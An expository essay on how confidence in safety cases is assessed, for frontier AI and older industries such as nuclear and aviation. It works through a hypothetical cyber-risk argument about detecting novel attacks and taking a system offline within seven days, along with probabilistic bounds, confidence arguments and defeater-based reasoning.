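# Assessing Confidence in a Safety Case and Finding Its Weakest Links

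## What a safety case is and where confidence enters it

A safety case is an organized argument, backed by evidence, that people can use a system safely enough for a particular purpose in a particular setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and offshore oil platforms, usually before a major decision, such as whether to build the system or switch it on. The developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company looks for flaws in it, and a board or regulator then decides whether to go ahead. Confidence here means the degree of belief that a claim is true, given the argument and evidence for it, so two safety cases can reach the same conclusion but warrant very different levels of confidence.

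The literature on AI mostly takes its definition of a safety case from Defence Standard 00-56, in which the UK Ministry of Defence calls for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components: the objectives a system has to meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope, meaning the conditions under which the case holds. The objectives concern outcomes. A developer can follow every recommended practice and still end up with an unsafe system, so a safety case has to explain why the tests run and standards followed show that the risk is acceptable, not just list them. The developer also bears the burden of proof, because reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe.

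### Where the practice comes from

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport traditionally assured safety by building to specific design rules. Buhl and colleagues write that a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s put that approach in doubt, since a company could follow the rules without ever assessing the safety of its system as a whole.

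The best-known turning point is Piper Alpha, the North Sea oil platform where 167 people died on 6 July 1988. The Cullen Inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first was that the law should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation (reproduced in Thompson and Taylor, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, 2018). Regulations made in 1992 put some of the inquiry's main recommendations into effect (UK Health and Safety Executive, *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, 1995).

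Critics have long complained, usually that safety cases give false assurance, because good ones are very hard to write and reviewers have trouble catching bad ones. There is little empirical evidence either way. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly think safety cases work, but acknowledge that this is hard to prove, since the absence of a disaster is weak evidence when the disaster would have been rare anyway.

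### Why AI developers took it up

Frontier AI, the usual name for the most capable general-purpose AI systems, is hard to write rules for because experts have little confidence about which precise precautions would be enough, and developers know far more about their systems than regulators do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that capabilities emerge unpredictably from training, that behaviour varies with the prompt, and that later fine-tuning can change the risks. Safety cases suit a field where methods keep changing, because developers choose their own methods and must justify the result.

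The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave much the same reason when it began a research programme on safety cases in 2024. It said that the field moves fast and developers approach safety differently, so each could build a case for its own system. AISI judged that, for the models of that time, tests showing that a model lacked certain dangerous capabilities were enough to rule out the most severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control. More capable models might need other kinds of argument, and AISI also wanted to sketch those before anyone depended on them.

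Anthropic and Google DeepMind had by then written something like safety cases into their plans for more capable models. OpenAI went further on paper in September 2026, when its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation, ideally amounting to a safety case, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company describes such cases as an "aspirational north star", which suggests that the practice still has far to go.

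Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, doubt that AI researchers have borrowed enough from safety cases in older industries. There, the safety case begins with the design and follows the system until it is scrapped. Much of the AI work instead justifies a finished model at release, on the grounds that testers found nothing wrong with it. They draw a comparison with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not merely because the test flights succeeded. This matters for confidence because a case that starts at release has only the test results as evidence.

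### The parts of the argument

A claim is a statement about the world that is either true or false. The top-level claim is the one the safety case is meant to establish, and it tends to be too broad to check directly. Writers therefore support it with subclaims, which are narrower claims that serve as its premises, and support those with still narrower ones. They stop at leaf claims, which are specific enough for evidence to support directly. Evidence can be a test result, a mathematical proof, a case study, an expert's judgement, or a record of how the developers worked.

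Arguments connect the claims to each other and to the evidence. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) relies mainly on two types. In decomposition, the writer breaks a claim into parts that together cover it. For example, to argue that a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, the writer lists the serious ways it could cause harm and addresses each one. In substitution, the writer replaces a claim that is hard to check with a similar one that is easier to check. For example, nobody can directly observe that a model is poor at finding weaknesses in real software, so the writer might claim instead that it failed a set of exercises in finding them, which can be observed. A further step, evidence incorporation, attaches evidence to a leaf claim.

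Each step works only under certain conditions, which the writer states in a side claim. The decomposition above needs a side claim that the list of harms is complete. The substitution needs a side claim that the exercises resemble the real thing and that the testers ran them properly. Such conditions are easy to leave out because they often seem obvious to whoever built the argument, and a reviewer who cannot see them has little reason to question them.

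Two notations are commonly used to draw these arguments. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) has the three elements in its name, usually with side claims attached to the arguments. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the 1990s, has six elements. Its goals, strategies and solutions correspond roughly to claims, arguments and evidence, and it has separate symbols for context, assumptions and justifications. Both notations produce a tree with the top-level claim at the root. Goemans and colleagues chose CAE because newcomers find it simpler, and the example below uses it too.

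### An example: seven days to take a system offline

The template by Goemans and colleagues is an inability argument, which holds that a model is not capable enough to do serious harm. Its claim is that deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. One branch covers conventional attacks, which testers can try out in advance. The other covers novel attacks, meaning AI-enabled attacks unlike any known type, which testers cannot try out because nobody has thought of them yet. For these, the template relies on watching for such attacks after release, revising the safety case when one appears, and pulling the system quickly if the case no longer holds.

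In the template, these three precautions appear as evidence directly beneath the claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks. Feakins and colleagues object that no argument there explains why the evidence supports the claim. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) had already expanded this part of the template into a fuller argument with hypothetical details. One fragment of that argument is small enough to follow completely.

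The fragment's main claim is that it takes at most seven days to detect a novel type of attack and take the AI system offline. Seven days matters because a neighbouring branch argues that a novel attack would not do more than $1 billion of damage in that time. (The two branches don't quite fit together. The historical record cited in the neighbouring branch counts seven days from detection, whereas the seven days here include the day spent detecting. A reviewer would want that fixed.)

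The week is split among three subclaims: that monitoring catches every novel attack within one day, that the company revises the safety case within five days of detection, and that it takes the system offline within one day of the top-level claim becoming false. The revision presumably comes second because it is how the company would learn that the top-level claim had become false. These limits add up to a week only if no time is lost between steps, so the argument includes a side claim that the steps follow one another without delay.

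Each subclaim is a leaf claim with its own evidence and its own side claim. The clearest example is removal, where the evidence is a successful test of the emergency protocol for taking the system down, and the side claim is that the test was representative of real conditions. It may not have been, because a drill costs a company very little, while a real shutdown means lost revenue and puts executives under pressure to keep the system running. Someone could therefore be satisfied that the drill went well and still doubt that a real shutdown would.

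Barrett and colleagues attach a probability to each of the seven quantities on which the fragment depends:

| Part of the argument | What it states | Probability of the subclaim, given its evidence | Probability of the side claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Monitoring catches every novel attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Revision | The company revises the safety case within five days of detection | 0.9 | 0.9 |
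| Removal | The company takes the system offline within one day of the top-level claim becoming false | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Joining side claim | The steps follow one another without delay | none | 0.8 |

The 0.6 in the detection row is the probability that monitoring catches every novel attack within a day, given the evidence offered. The 0.8 next to it is for the side claim about that evidence. The joining side claim has only one number, because it concerns how the three subclaims fit together and has no subclaim of its own.

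Barrett and colleagues invented all seven numbers to illustrate a method. They don't present the fragment as a strong argument, and they note that it considers only monetary harm. The fragment is a useful example because it is short and has every type of part a larger safety case would have.

### Why a yes or no is not enough

Without the numbers, the fragment states only that detection and removal take at most seven days. The sentence would read the same if the figure for detection were 0.99, so a regulator who saw only the conclusion could not tell that the monitoring was given only slightly better than even odds.

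The same goes for "does not pose unacceptable risk", and for nearly every top-level claim in the AI literature. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the claims in their own template are binary, as though a claim with enough support were 100% true, when in practice developers would be more confident in some claims than in others. They suggest assigning each claim a probability and carrying the probabilities up through the structure. Barrett and colleagues then tried this. Buhl and colleagues likewise expect a developer to explain how confident it is in each claim and in the final objective.

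How confident a developer needs to be depends on what could go wrong. Older industries have standards that partly settle this. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for a method of building and assessing safety cases, cites the graded levels used for safety-critical systems, which run from 1 to 4 in one scheme and from E to A in another, with assurance becoming more demanding at each step. Standards for car electronics and aircraft software set out how much work a given level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues found no equivalent for frontier AI, so each developer has to decide for itself when it has done enough, and a plain "yes" to the safety case's main claim doesn't help it decide.

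"How sure should we be?" is really several questions, and it is easy to answer one while thinking one has answered another.

An argument is sound when its steps are valid and its premises have enough support for a reader to accept them. Without the side claim about delays, the seven-day conclusion would not follow even if all three subclaims were certain, because the company might wait two weeks between detecting the attack and starting the revision.

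A reader can accept a premise for the purposes of an argument and still have some doubt about it, and the fragment has seven places where such doubt can arise. Even someone who finds nothing wrong with the reasoning may therefore think the conclusion too uncertain to base a deployment on.

Detection seems to limit that belief the most, since its 0.6 is the lowest number in the table. But attackers work hard to avoid being noticed, and better monitoring might be slow to build or out of reach, while a more realistic shutdown drill could be arranged in a month. A team with limited time might improve its safety case more by starting with the drill.

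## Confidence in a claim and the risk the claim allows

The seven-day claim includes no probability, and the numbers in the table measure only how strongly someone believes its parts. Suppose the company claimed instead that detection and removal take at most seven days for 95% of novel attacks. That claim would allow the other 5% to take longer, and a reviewer who had read the evidence might still be only 80% sure that the claim was true.

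Barrett and colleagues use weather forecasting to distinguish confidence in a claim from the risk the claim allows. If a forecaster predicts sun tomorrow, and such forecasts have come true 19 times out of 20, anyone who expects that record to continue can have 95% confidence in the forecast. The 95% describes the forecasting method, so it is separate from any probability in the forecast itself, such as a 10% chance of rain. The analogy is slightly too favorable to safety cases, because a forecaster finds out the next day whether the forecast was right, while a developer may never find out whether the safety case was.

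Software testing gives an example with both numbers in it. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider software that has to respond correctly each time something calls on it, as a reactor's shutdown system does. Engineers call each such occasion a demand. If the software handles 4,602 test demands without failing, the testers can claim with 99% confidence that it fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. (Software that failed exactly that often would have about a 1% chance of getting through the test, since 0.999 to the power 4,602 is about 0.01.)

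The one in 1,000 expresses aleatory uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what will happen in the world. The 99% expresses epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the limits of what the testers know. They could raise the 99% by testing for longer, without changing the software. The 99% also depends on the assumptions that the test demands resemble real ones and that the testers noticed every failure. Anyone who doubts either assumption should have less than 99% confidence.

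### Probabilities inside and outside the argument

When a claim includes a probability, the safety case has to argue for that probability. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, call this an internal assessment. Some nuclear safety cases use it. The top-level claim might be that a shutdown system fails on at most one demand in 10,000, and the argument below it then has to use failure rates at every level. In an external assessment, the claim contains no probability ("the software has no critical faults"), and someone outside the argument estimates how likely the claim is to be true. All seven numbers in the cyber example come from external assessment.

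Bloomfield and Rushby advise developers who need to defend a particular failure rate to argue for it internally, because external figures are much rougher. In a later report, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they suggest that the two can be combined by treating random events such as sensor failures internally and doubts about the evidence externally.

A developer can also justify a probability indirectly, by showing that it followed a standard engineers already associate with that probability. This makes the argument much shorter, but it only works in industries that have such a standard.

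### Claiming less with more confidence

Developers can often gain confidence in a claim by making it weaker. Barrett and colleagues compare the claim that a system poses no cyber risk with the claim that the probability of harm above some number of dollars or lives is at most some percentage. The second claim allows some risk, so the same evidence supports it better. It is also less useful to whoever decides on deployment, because they must then judge whether the percentage is acceptable.

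British regulators accepted a weaker reliability claim for the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. Bishop and colleagues recount that the reactor's software-based protection system was originally meant to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but industry experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that it could tolerate one failure in 1,000 demands, partly because the simpler hardware backup could support a stronger claim. This finding justified relaxing the requirement, and the regulators accepted the system on that basis. Extensive testing after licensing supported the weaker figure with high confidence.

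Doubt can make such a retreat necessary even when the most likely failure rate looks acceptable. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) use the safety integrity levels of an industrial standard, which are bands of failure probability. Level 2 runs from one in 1,000 to one in 100, and level 1 from one in 100 to one in 10. They imagine an expert whose best guess is 0.003, well inside level 2. A failure probability can't go below zero but can be far higher than the best guess, so the average of the plausible values rises as the expert's doubt grows. In their model, that average is in level 1 once confidence in level 2 or better drops below about 67%.

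They also asked 12 safety experts to judge a real design. Three gave it a very high failure rate. The main group was about 90% confident that it met level 2 or better, yet the average failure probability implied by their answers was 0.01, the boundary between levels 1 and 2. The sample is small, but the result fits a habit that Bloomfield and colleagues describe among safety assessors, who may treat a system as level 1 when the evidence points to level 2.

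### One figure from two

Someone deciding whether to deploy a system needs the chance of harm after allowing for the possibility that the safety case is wrong. Call the confidence that the argument is right P_ok. If it is right, the risk is R_ok, the figure in the claim. If it is wrong, the risk is some other figure, R_notok. The argument must be either right or wrong, so the overall risk R is the average of the two risks, weighted by how likely each situation is:

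R = P_ok × R_ok + (1 − P_ok) × R_notok

Suppose a developer claims a risk of one in a million, and a reviewer is 99% confident that the argument for it is right. The reviewer thinks the risk is one in 100 if the argument is wrong. The overall risk is then (0.99 × 0.000001) + (0.01 × 0.01), or about one in 10,000. This is a hundred times the claimed risk, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the argument is wrong.

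Changing one number at a time shows where effort would pay off:

| Confidence in the argument | Risk if it is right | Risk if it is wrong | Overall risk, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 99% | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 99% | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 99% | 1 in a million | certain | 1 in 100 |

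Making the claim a thousand times stronger barely reduces the risk here. Cutting the doubt to a tenth cuts the risk to about a ninth, and limiting the harm done when the argument is wrong reduces it even more. However, R_notok, the risk if the argument is wrong, is usually unknown, as Strigini (2023) remarked in a workshop talk about the same formula.

### The worst case

Bishop and colleagues asked what anyone can conclude from an expert's single statement that, with confidence 1 − x, the system's probability of failure on a demand is no more than y. The expert's doubt is therefore x. The statement does not specify how far below y the true probability might be, or how far above y it might be if the claim is false.

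To be safe, they assume the worst on both counts. Whenever the claim is true, the failure probability is exactly y. Whenever it is false, the system fails every time. The overall probability of failure is then

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

which is the earlier formula with R_notok set to 1. No set of beliefs that fits the expert's statement can give a higher figure.

With 95% confidence, x is 0.05 and the bound is 0.05 + 0.95y, which stays above 5% however small y is. A developer who is 95% sure that the chance of disaster is at most one in a billion can guarantee, from those two numbers alone, only that it is at most slightly over 5%. To guarantee one failure in 1,000 from a claim of one in 10,000, the expert would need 99.91% confidence.

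Bishop and colleagues call this result disappointing and too conservative to be of practical use by itself. The worst case assumes that a system whose safety claim is false fails every time, and a single success rules that out. In their example, an expert is 99% confident that the failure probability is at most 0.0005. The worst-case failure probability is about 0.0105 before any operation and about 0.00057 after 50 demands without a failure. More successes bring it closer to 0.0005 but never below, unless the expert gives some probability to the software having no faults.

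Like the testing example, this relief assumes that the demands are typical of real use and that somebody would notice a failure. These assumptions fit novel cyberattacks badly. Attackers choose what to try, so months of ordinary use reveal little about an attack nobody has thought of. A company with poor monitoring might also count an undetected attack as successful operation.

A safety case can also reduce the worst-case risk by including what Strigini (2025) calls a backup claim, a weaker claim that evidence supports even if the main claim is false. For example, if the main claim of one in ten million is wrong, other facts may still support one in 10,000. With 99% confidence in the main claim and certainty in the backup, the overall risk is about 1.1 in a million instead of one in 100. Strigini notes that regulators like to see such evidence and thinks they are right, although it would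 be superfluous if the main claim were certain.

One claim in the cyber template is that the system would not help attackers with conventional attacks even without safeguards. Evidence that the safeguards work does not support that claim, so a developer might leave the evidence out. But it would matter a great deal if the model turned out to be more capable than the tests suggested.

### When the argument is less certain than its conclusion

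*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the weighted average to catastrophes too unlikely for anyone to build up a record of them. Its main case is the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, which some critics feared might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth.

A risk report gives the probability of disaster only on the condition that its own argument is sound. It can allow for errors in some parts of the argument, but it cannot fully allow for an error in the whole, because that would take a further argument about the first one. So there may still be some risk even when a report calls a disaster impossible.

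Ord and colleagues next argue that careful people make serious mistakes fairly often. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. They divide the possible errors into theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age contained an error of theory, because nobody then knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. As for calculation, studies of hospital drug charts, where mistakes can be fatal, suggest dose errors in 1–2% of cases.

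The last premise is that if the argument is flawed, disaster may be much more likely than the report's figure. Suppose the report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, the chance of a flaw is one in 1,000, and the chance of disaster given a flaw is also one in 1,000. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. If the disaster happened, a flaw in the report would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

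For the collider, they worked backwards from an acceptable number of deaths. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the chance of a flaw in the safety argument was as low as one in 10,000, then the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They saw no good reason to be so sure, and concluded that the safety report should not be treated as final. Physicists were much less worried. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake, however good the physics is.

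The safety case for an older collider, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States, contained a real flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural particle collisions had not destroyed the Earth or other bodies in space. But people can only find themselves on a planet that survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks. Two researchers published this objection after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion a year, lower than the bound of about two in a billion in an influential earlier analysis.

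The episode therefore supports the premise that experts miss flaws, but gives little support to the premise that a flaw means danger, because an unsound argument can have a true conclusion. If P_ok in the formula is the probability that the argument is sound, R_notok has to include the cases where the argument fails but the system is safe. R_notok will then usually be lower than the risk in cases where the safety claim itself is false, which is the risk that Bishop and colleagues' bound assumes.

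A risk estimate of one in a billion can rise much further than it can fall. This is how Ord and colleagues answer the objection that uncertainty might just as well lower the risk as raise it, which they accept in general. For the same reason, their argument hardly matters for moderate risks, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%.

Using several independent arguments for the same conclusion reduces the chance that all of them fail. This is a reply to the objection that no safety report could ever be good enough because no argument is ever certain. The collider's safety report, for example, argued that black holes would decay, that any stable ones would probably keep an electric charge, and that if they neither decayed nor kept a charge, the survival of dense stars would still rule out the dangerous kind.

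Ord and colleagues address the objection that this reasoning might forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They reply that, without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a similar worry called "Pascal's mugging", where a big enough imagined disaster outweighs any improbability, and replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is a fair answer, but it also means that the correction matters most for developers who claim a very low risk.

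The weakest point in Ord and colleagues' argument is the chance of disaster given a flaw. Their conclusion depends on this chance, but they admit that we have very little idea what it is. If it were also one in a billion, the report's figure would stand. Their argument therefore doesn't show that the risk is high, but it does mean that anyone who quotes a tiny figure should explain why a flaw is so unlikely or why a flaw would be so unlikely to lead to disaster.

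### How much confidence the stakes demand

The more serious the possible harm, the smaller the risk a decision-maker will accept, and the less doubt the safety case can leave. If a wrong argument would mean a risk of one in 100, keeping the overall risk to about one in 10,000 requires 99% confidence in the argument. Keeping it to about one in a million requires 99.99%, even if the claimed risk is negligible.

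In commercial aviation, an extreme case, regulators require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire service life of an aircraft type. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, translate this into roughly one failure in a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about 115,000 years. A safety case can't directly supply that confidence either. If faulty software were certain to fail, the developer would have to be 99.9999999% sure that the software had no critical faults, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider completely implausible.

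One explanation of how certification works is that regulators never need the whole guarantee at once. Given more than 90% confidence that there are no critical faults, n hours without failure make about another 10n hours without failure likely. Test flights can therefore justify the first few months with a small fleet, those months can justify the next few with a larger one, and so on. This explanation reconstructs the logic after the fact, and it relies on operators reporting every incident and fixing the cause.

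The graded levels for aircraft software come from the DO-178C guidance, which reserves Level A for software whose failure could be catastrophic. According to *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015), a developer must meet 71 objectives at Level A, 69 at B, 62 at C and 26 at D. The number that someone independent must carry out falls by a larger proportion, from 33 at Level A to 21, 8 and 5. Level D also drops the layer of detailed requirements between the general requirements and the code, so reviewers have to trace from one to the other in one large step instead of two smaller ones.

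In the indirect assessment described earlier, engineers read Level A as good enough for a failure probability of one in a billion, and Level D for one in 1,000. DO-178C doesn't explain why its objectives justify those figures, and Rushby notes that people trust it largely because aircraft built under it have been extraordinarily safe. Similarly, Bishop and colleagues found that the general industrial standard behind the safety integrity levels requires more evidence at higher levels but gives no guidance on how confident anyone should be that a system belongs in its level. A British study group on nuclear software discussed a principle that developers should be "As Confident As Reasonably Practicable", but regulators had not adopted it when Bishop and colleagues wrote.

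A frontier AI developer has no such level to cite, and therefore no corresponding probability. Barrett and colleagues work out what the cyber example would need to reach 95% confidence, but no standard sets that figure.

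## Stating doubts in words with confidence arguments and defeaters

A reviewer cannot tell from the 0.6 for detection in the cyber example what might be wrong. Attackers may hide too well, the monitoring team may be slow to read its alerts, or someone may have tested an old version of the monitoring software. Each doubt needs a different remedy, and a company can write them all down without agreeing on a number.

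Some safety engineers write a second argument about how far to trust the safety argument. Others list the reasons for doubt and count how many they have removed. Under Assurance 2.0, nobody may accept a claim while a doubt about it is open.

### A separate argument for confidence

Most safety cases mix claims about the system, such as that a pump stops when it overheats, with claims about the work behind the safety case, such as that the testers followed their procedure. In 2011, *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, proposed separating the two. The safety argument would contain only claims about the system and how it controls each hazard. An accompanying confidence argument would give the reasons to trust the safety argument.

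They separated the two arguments for practical reasons. Writers tend to include anything that might bear on safety, so the case grows until reviewers struggle to find its structure. Writers also leave out necessary steps, because gaps are hard to notice in so much material. With two arguments, a reviewer can follow the safety argument first and then look up the reasons for trusting any part that seems weak.

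The two arguments connect at assurance claim points, which appear in GSN as small black rectangles on the links of the diagram. Each marks something assumed in the safety argument. One kind goes on an inference, meaning a step from subclaims to the claim above them, such as the step from the three time limits to seven days in the cyber example. Another goes on context, such as a list of hazards or a definition of "novel attack". The third goes on evidence, such as the monitoring evidence for the detection subclaim.

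At each claim point, the author has to convince a skeptical reader that there are grounds for believing the assertion, that someone has looked for the remaining gaps in knowledge, and that those gaps are too small to matter. Hawkins and colleagues call such a gap an assurance deficit. For evidence, the author argues separately that it is trustworthy (free from flaws) and that it is appropriate (the right kind for the claim). Trustworthiness is usually easier to argue, so an author who had to make only one argument might not address appropriateness.

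Suppose the evidence for detection is a log of 40 attacks, all of which the monitoring caught within a day. The company could establish that the log is trustworthy by checking the timestamps, confirming the software version and showing that nobody had edited the entries. But the log includes only attacks that the monitoring caught, so the company could not use it to work out how many were missed. The confidence argument should record the unknown number of missed attacks as an assurance deficit.

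A deficit is something nobody has checked, and checking it may produce evidence for or against the claim. An author can accept a deficit on the grounds that contrary evidence probably doesn't exist or would barely weaken the safety argument. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary insulin pump. The safety argument relies on the pump's design document, which a faulty word processor might have corrupted. They accept this deficit because nobody has reported such faults in the word processor and tests of the finished pump would reveal any errors in the document.

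Neither excuse applies to detection. Barrett and colleagues point out that attackers have sometimes exploited security weaknesses for long periods before anyone noticed, so contrary evidence may well exist. Such evidence would also seriously weaken the safety argument, because the seven-day claim depends directly on detection.

A developer who cannot accept a deficit can redesign the system, restrict its use, add independent evidence to the safety argument, or strengthen the evidence in the confidence argument. For detection, the company might give the model only to customers it has vetted, or hire outsiders to attack it in ways its own staff have not seen. The company could keep adding such measures indefinitely, so Hawkins and colleagues suggest matching the effort spent on a deficit to the risk it poses. Experts would judge that risk from how likely the assertion is to be false and how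 much this would damage the safety argument.

The confidence argument also needs trust, because it has its own inferences and evidence. A reader who wanted a reason to trust the tests may want another to trust the report on the testers. If every argument needed a further one behind it, the company would never finish. Hawkins and colleagues stop once no reasonable observer would deny that the cited document counts in favor of the claim. This ends the regress, but weak evidence also meets that standard.

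A better reply is that many confidence arguments end in simple facts that a reviewer can check directly, such as which software version the testers used. This doesn't help with the hard cases. For example, it is equally hard in either argument to judge whether a log of caught attacks is any evidence about missed ones.

The method also takes a lot of work. Hawkins and colleagues concede that people writing a large safety case may have to choose which claim points to cover, starting with those that support the most important reductions in risk. They add that someone has to review the deficits together, because lines of argument that seem independent may share a deficit. If the company relied on the same incident team to detect attacks and to revise the safety case, a doubt about that team would weaken both subclaims.

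The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) adopted this idea by adding claim points to the notation, and *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* proposes similar links to a separate argument about how people operate the system. Such an argument would suit the cyber example because all three of its subclaims concern what the company does after release.

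### Starting from the reasons for doubt

In an eliminative argument, the author lists the reasons to doubt a claim and then tries to show that each is false. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, and Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) applied it to safety cases in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*. They call each of these reasons a defeater and sort defeaters by what they attack. Their example is the argument that Harry is a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda.

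| Defeater | What it attacks | Harry's citizenship | Detection within a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Harry renounced British citizenship | One attack went unnoticed for three weeks |
| Undermining | The evidence | Harry was born in London | Staff backdated entries in the log |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | Both of Harry's parents were foreigners not legally settled in Bermuda | The log covers only familiar kinds of attack |

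A rebutting defeater, if true, makes the claim false. The other two kinds only remove the reason for believing it. If Harry was born in London, he may well still be British, and if his parents were foreign, he may have gained citizenship later.

Knowing a defeater's type helps a developer choose a remedy. A second log with accurate dates would deal with the backdating but would not make familiar attacks more informative about novel ones. The labels vary between authors, though. The *Assurance 2.0* manifesto has only two types and counts inadequate evidence as undercutting.

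The same doubt can also be a different type of defeater depending on which claim it attacks. Barrett and colleagues imagine evidence that the company would not follow its shutdown protocol under pressure. This evidence rebuts the side claim that the shutdown test was representative. In the argument for the removal subclaim, it undercuts the inference from a successful test to a successful shutdown.

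Each kind of evidence tends to fail in familiar ways, so authors can base some defeaters on known failures. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) lists some for static analysis, in which a tool checks code for errors without running it. The tool may be unable to detect certain errors, someone may have used it incorrectly, a reviewer may have dismissed a warning about a real error, or the tool may not have analyzed all the code.

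### Counting the doubts removed

If an author has identified n defeaters and shown i of them to be false, Goodenough and colleagues score the claim i/n. They call this a Baconian probability, following the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. A score of 0/n means that nobody has removed any of the doubts yet, but it does not show that the claim is false.

They work through a program made of four blocks of code. The claim is that no block contains an error so bad that the block fails every time it runs. A single successful test runs three of the four blocks. There are eight defeaters:

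- Four are rebutting defeaters, one for each block, and the test removes three of them.
- One undercutting defeater is that a block might run successfully and still contain such an error. A proof removes it, because the definition of the error rules this out.
- Three are undermining defeaters: the testers may have misjudged the result, tested the wrong version, or misrecorded which blocks ran. Nobody has removed any of these.

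The score is 4/8, which does not mean 50%. It should not be shortened to 1/2, because that would hide how many doubts there were.

In ordinary probability, by contrast, if each block has a one in 1,000 chance of such an error, the program is already 99.6% likely to be free of them before any test, and the test raises this only to 99.9%. Goodenough and colleagues find the count more informative because the score for the four blocks rises from 0/4 to 3/4 and a reader can see which block still needs a test.

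But the score depends on how the author divides up the doubts. This program has only two paths, so an author who argued path by path would report 1/2 for the same test instead of 3/4. One doubt remains either way, and Goodenough and colleagues warn against comparing scores from different arguments. If 15,000 successful tests have already removed a defeater, another 15,000 don't change the score, even though longer testing can justify more confidence in a system's reliability.

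The score is least informative when the doubts differ in importance. Suppose an author lists ten doubts about detection. Nine are minor and easy to settle, such as whether the server's clock was right and whether the log was the latest copy. The tenth is that the monitoring cannot detect an attack designed to avoid it. If the author removes the first nine, the score is 9/10, although the monitoring may still be useless against novel attacks. Removing only the tenth would have helped far more but scored 1/10. The author could also raise the score from 9/10 to 99/100 by splitting the nine minor doubts into 99 smaller ones.

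The problem gets worse higher up the argument, because Goodenough and colleagues score a higher claim by pooling all the defeaters below it. Suppose revision and removal each score 10/10, and the author has also removed the one doubt about how the three steps fit together. If the subclaims share no doubts, the seven-day claim then scores 30/31, even though the one remaining doubt, about detection, is fatal.

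Goodenough and colleagues acknowledged that the score should allow for how likely or important each defeater is, but left this for later work. By 2015 Goodenough was giving defeaters a "probability of elimination", which a developer would lower when contrary evidence appeared. This partly solves the problem by bringing back the numerical judgements that the count was meant to avoid.

Weighting the defeaters would not help with doubts that nobody has listed. Graydon points out in *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* that a claim can have a high score and a low chance of being true if the list leaves out important defeaters. Graydon adds that experts who estimated the probability directly might also overlook important defeaters. The method's most useful product is therefore the list of remaining doubts, and a reviewer who sees a score of 9/10 should ask which defeater is unresolved.

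### Whether removing a doubt raises confidence

Goodenough and colleagues hold that confidence grows with each doubt removed. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether removing a defeater raises confidence or only restores the confidence the reader had before somebody mentioned the doubt.

Both can happen, depending on whether the reader had already allowed for the doubt. Two readers might each have 0.6 confidence in the detection subclaim and think it would be false if staff had backdated the log. The first has already allowed for a 10% chance of backdating, so an audit that rules it out raises this reader's confidence to 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.67. The second has never thought about backdating. Hearing of the same 10% chance lowers this reader's confidence to 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54, and the audit only brings it back to 0.6. The Baconian score is the same for both readers.

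The second reader may not return to exactly 0.6. Learning that the authors had overlooked backdating might make the reader wonder what else they had overlooked. A reader who learns that determined critics searched for weeks and found only a false alarm, however, might reasonably become more confident than before. A long list of refuted objections is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who looked for them.

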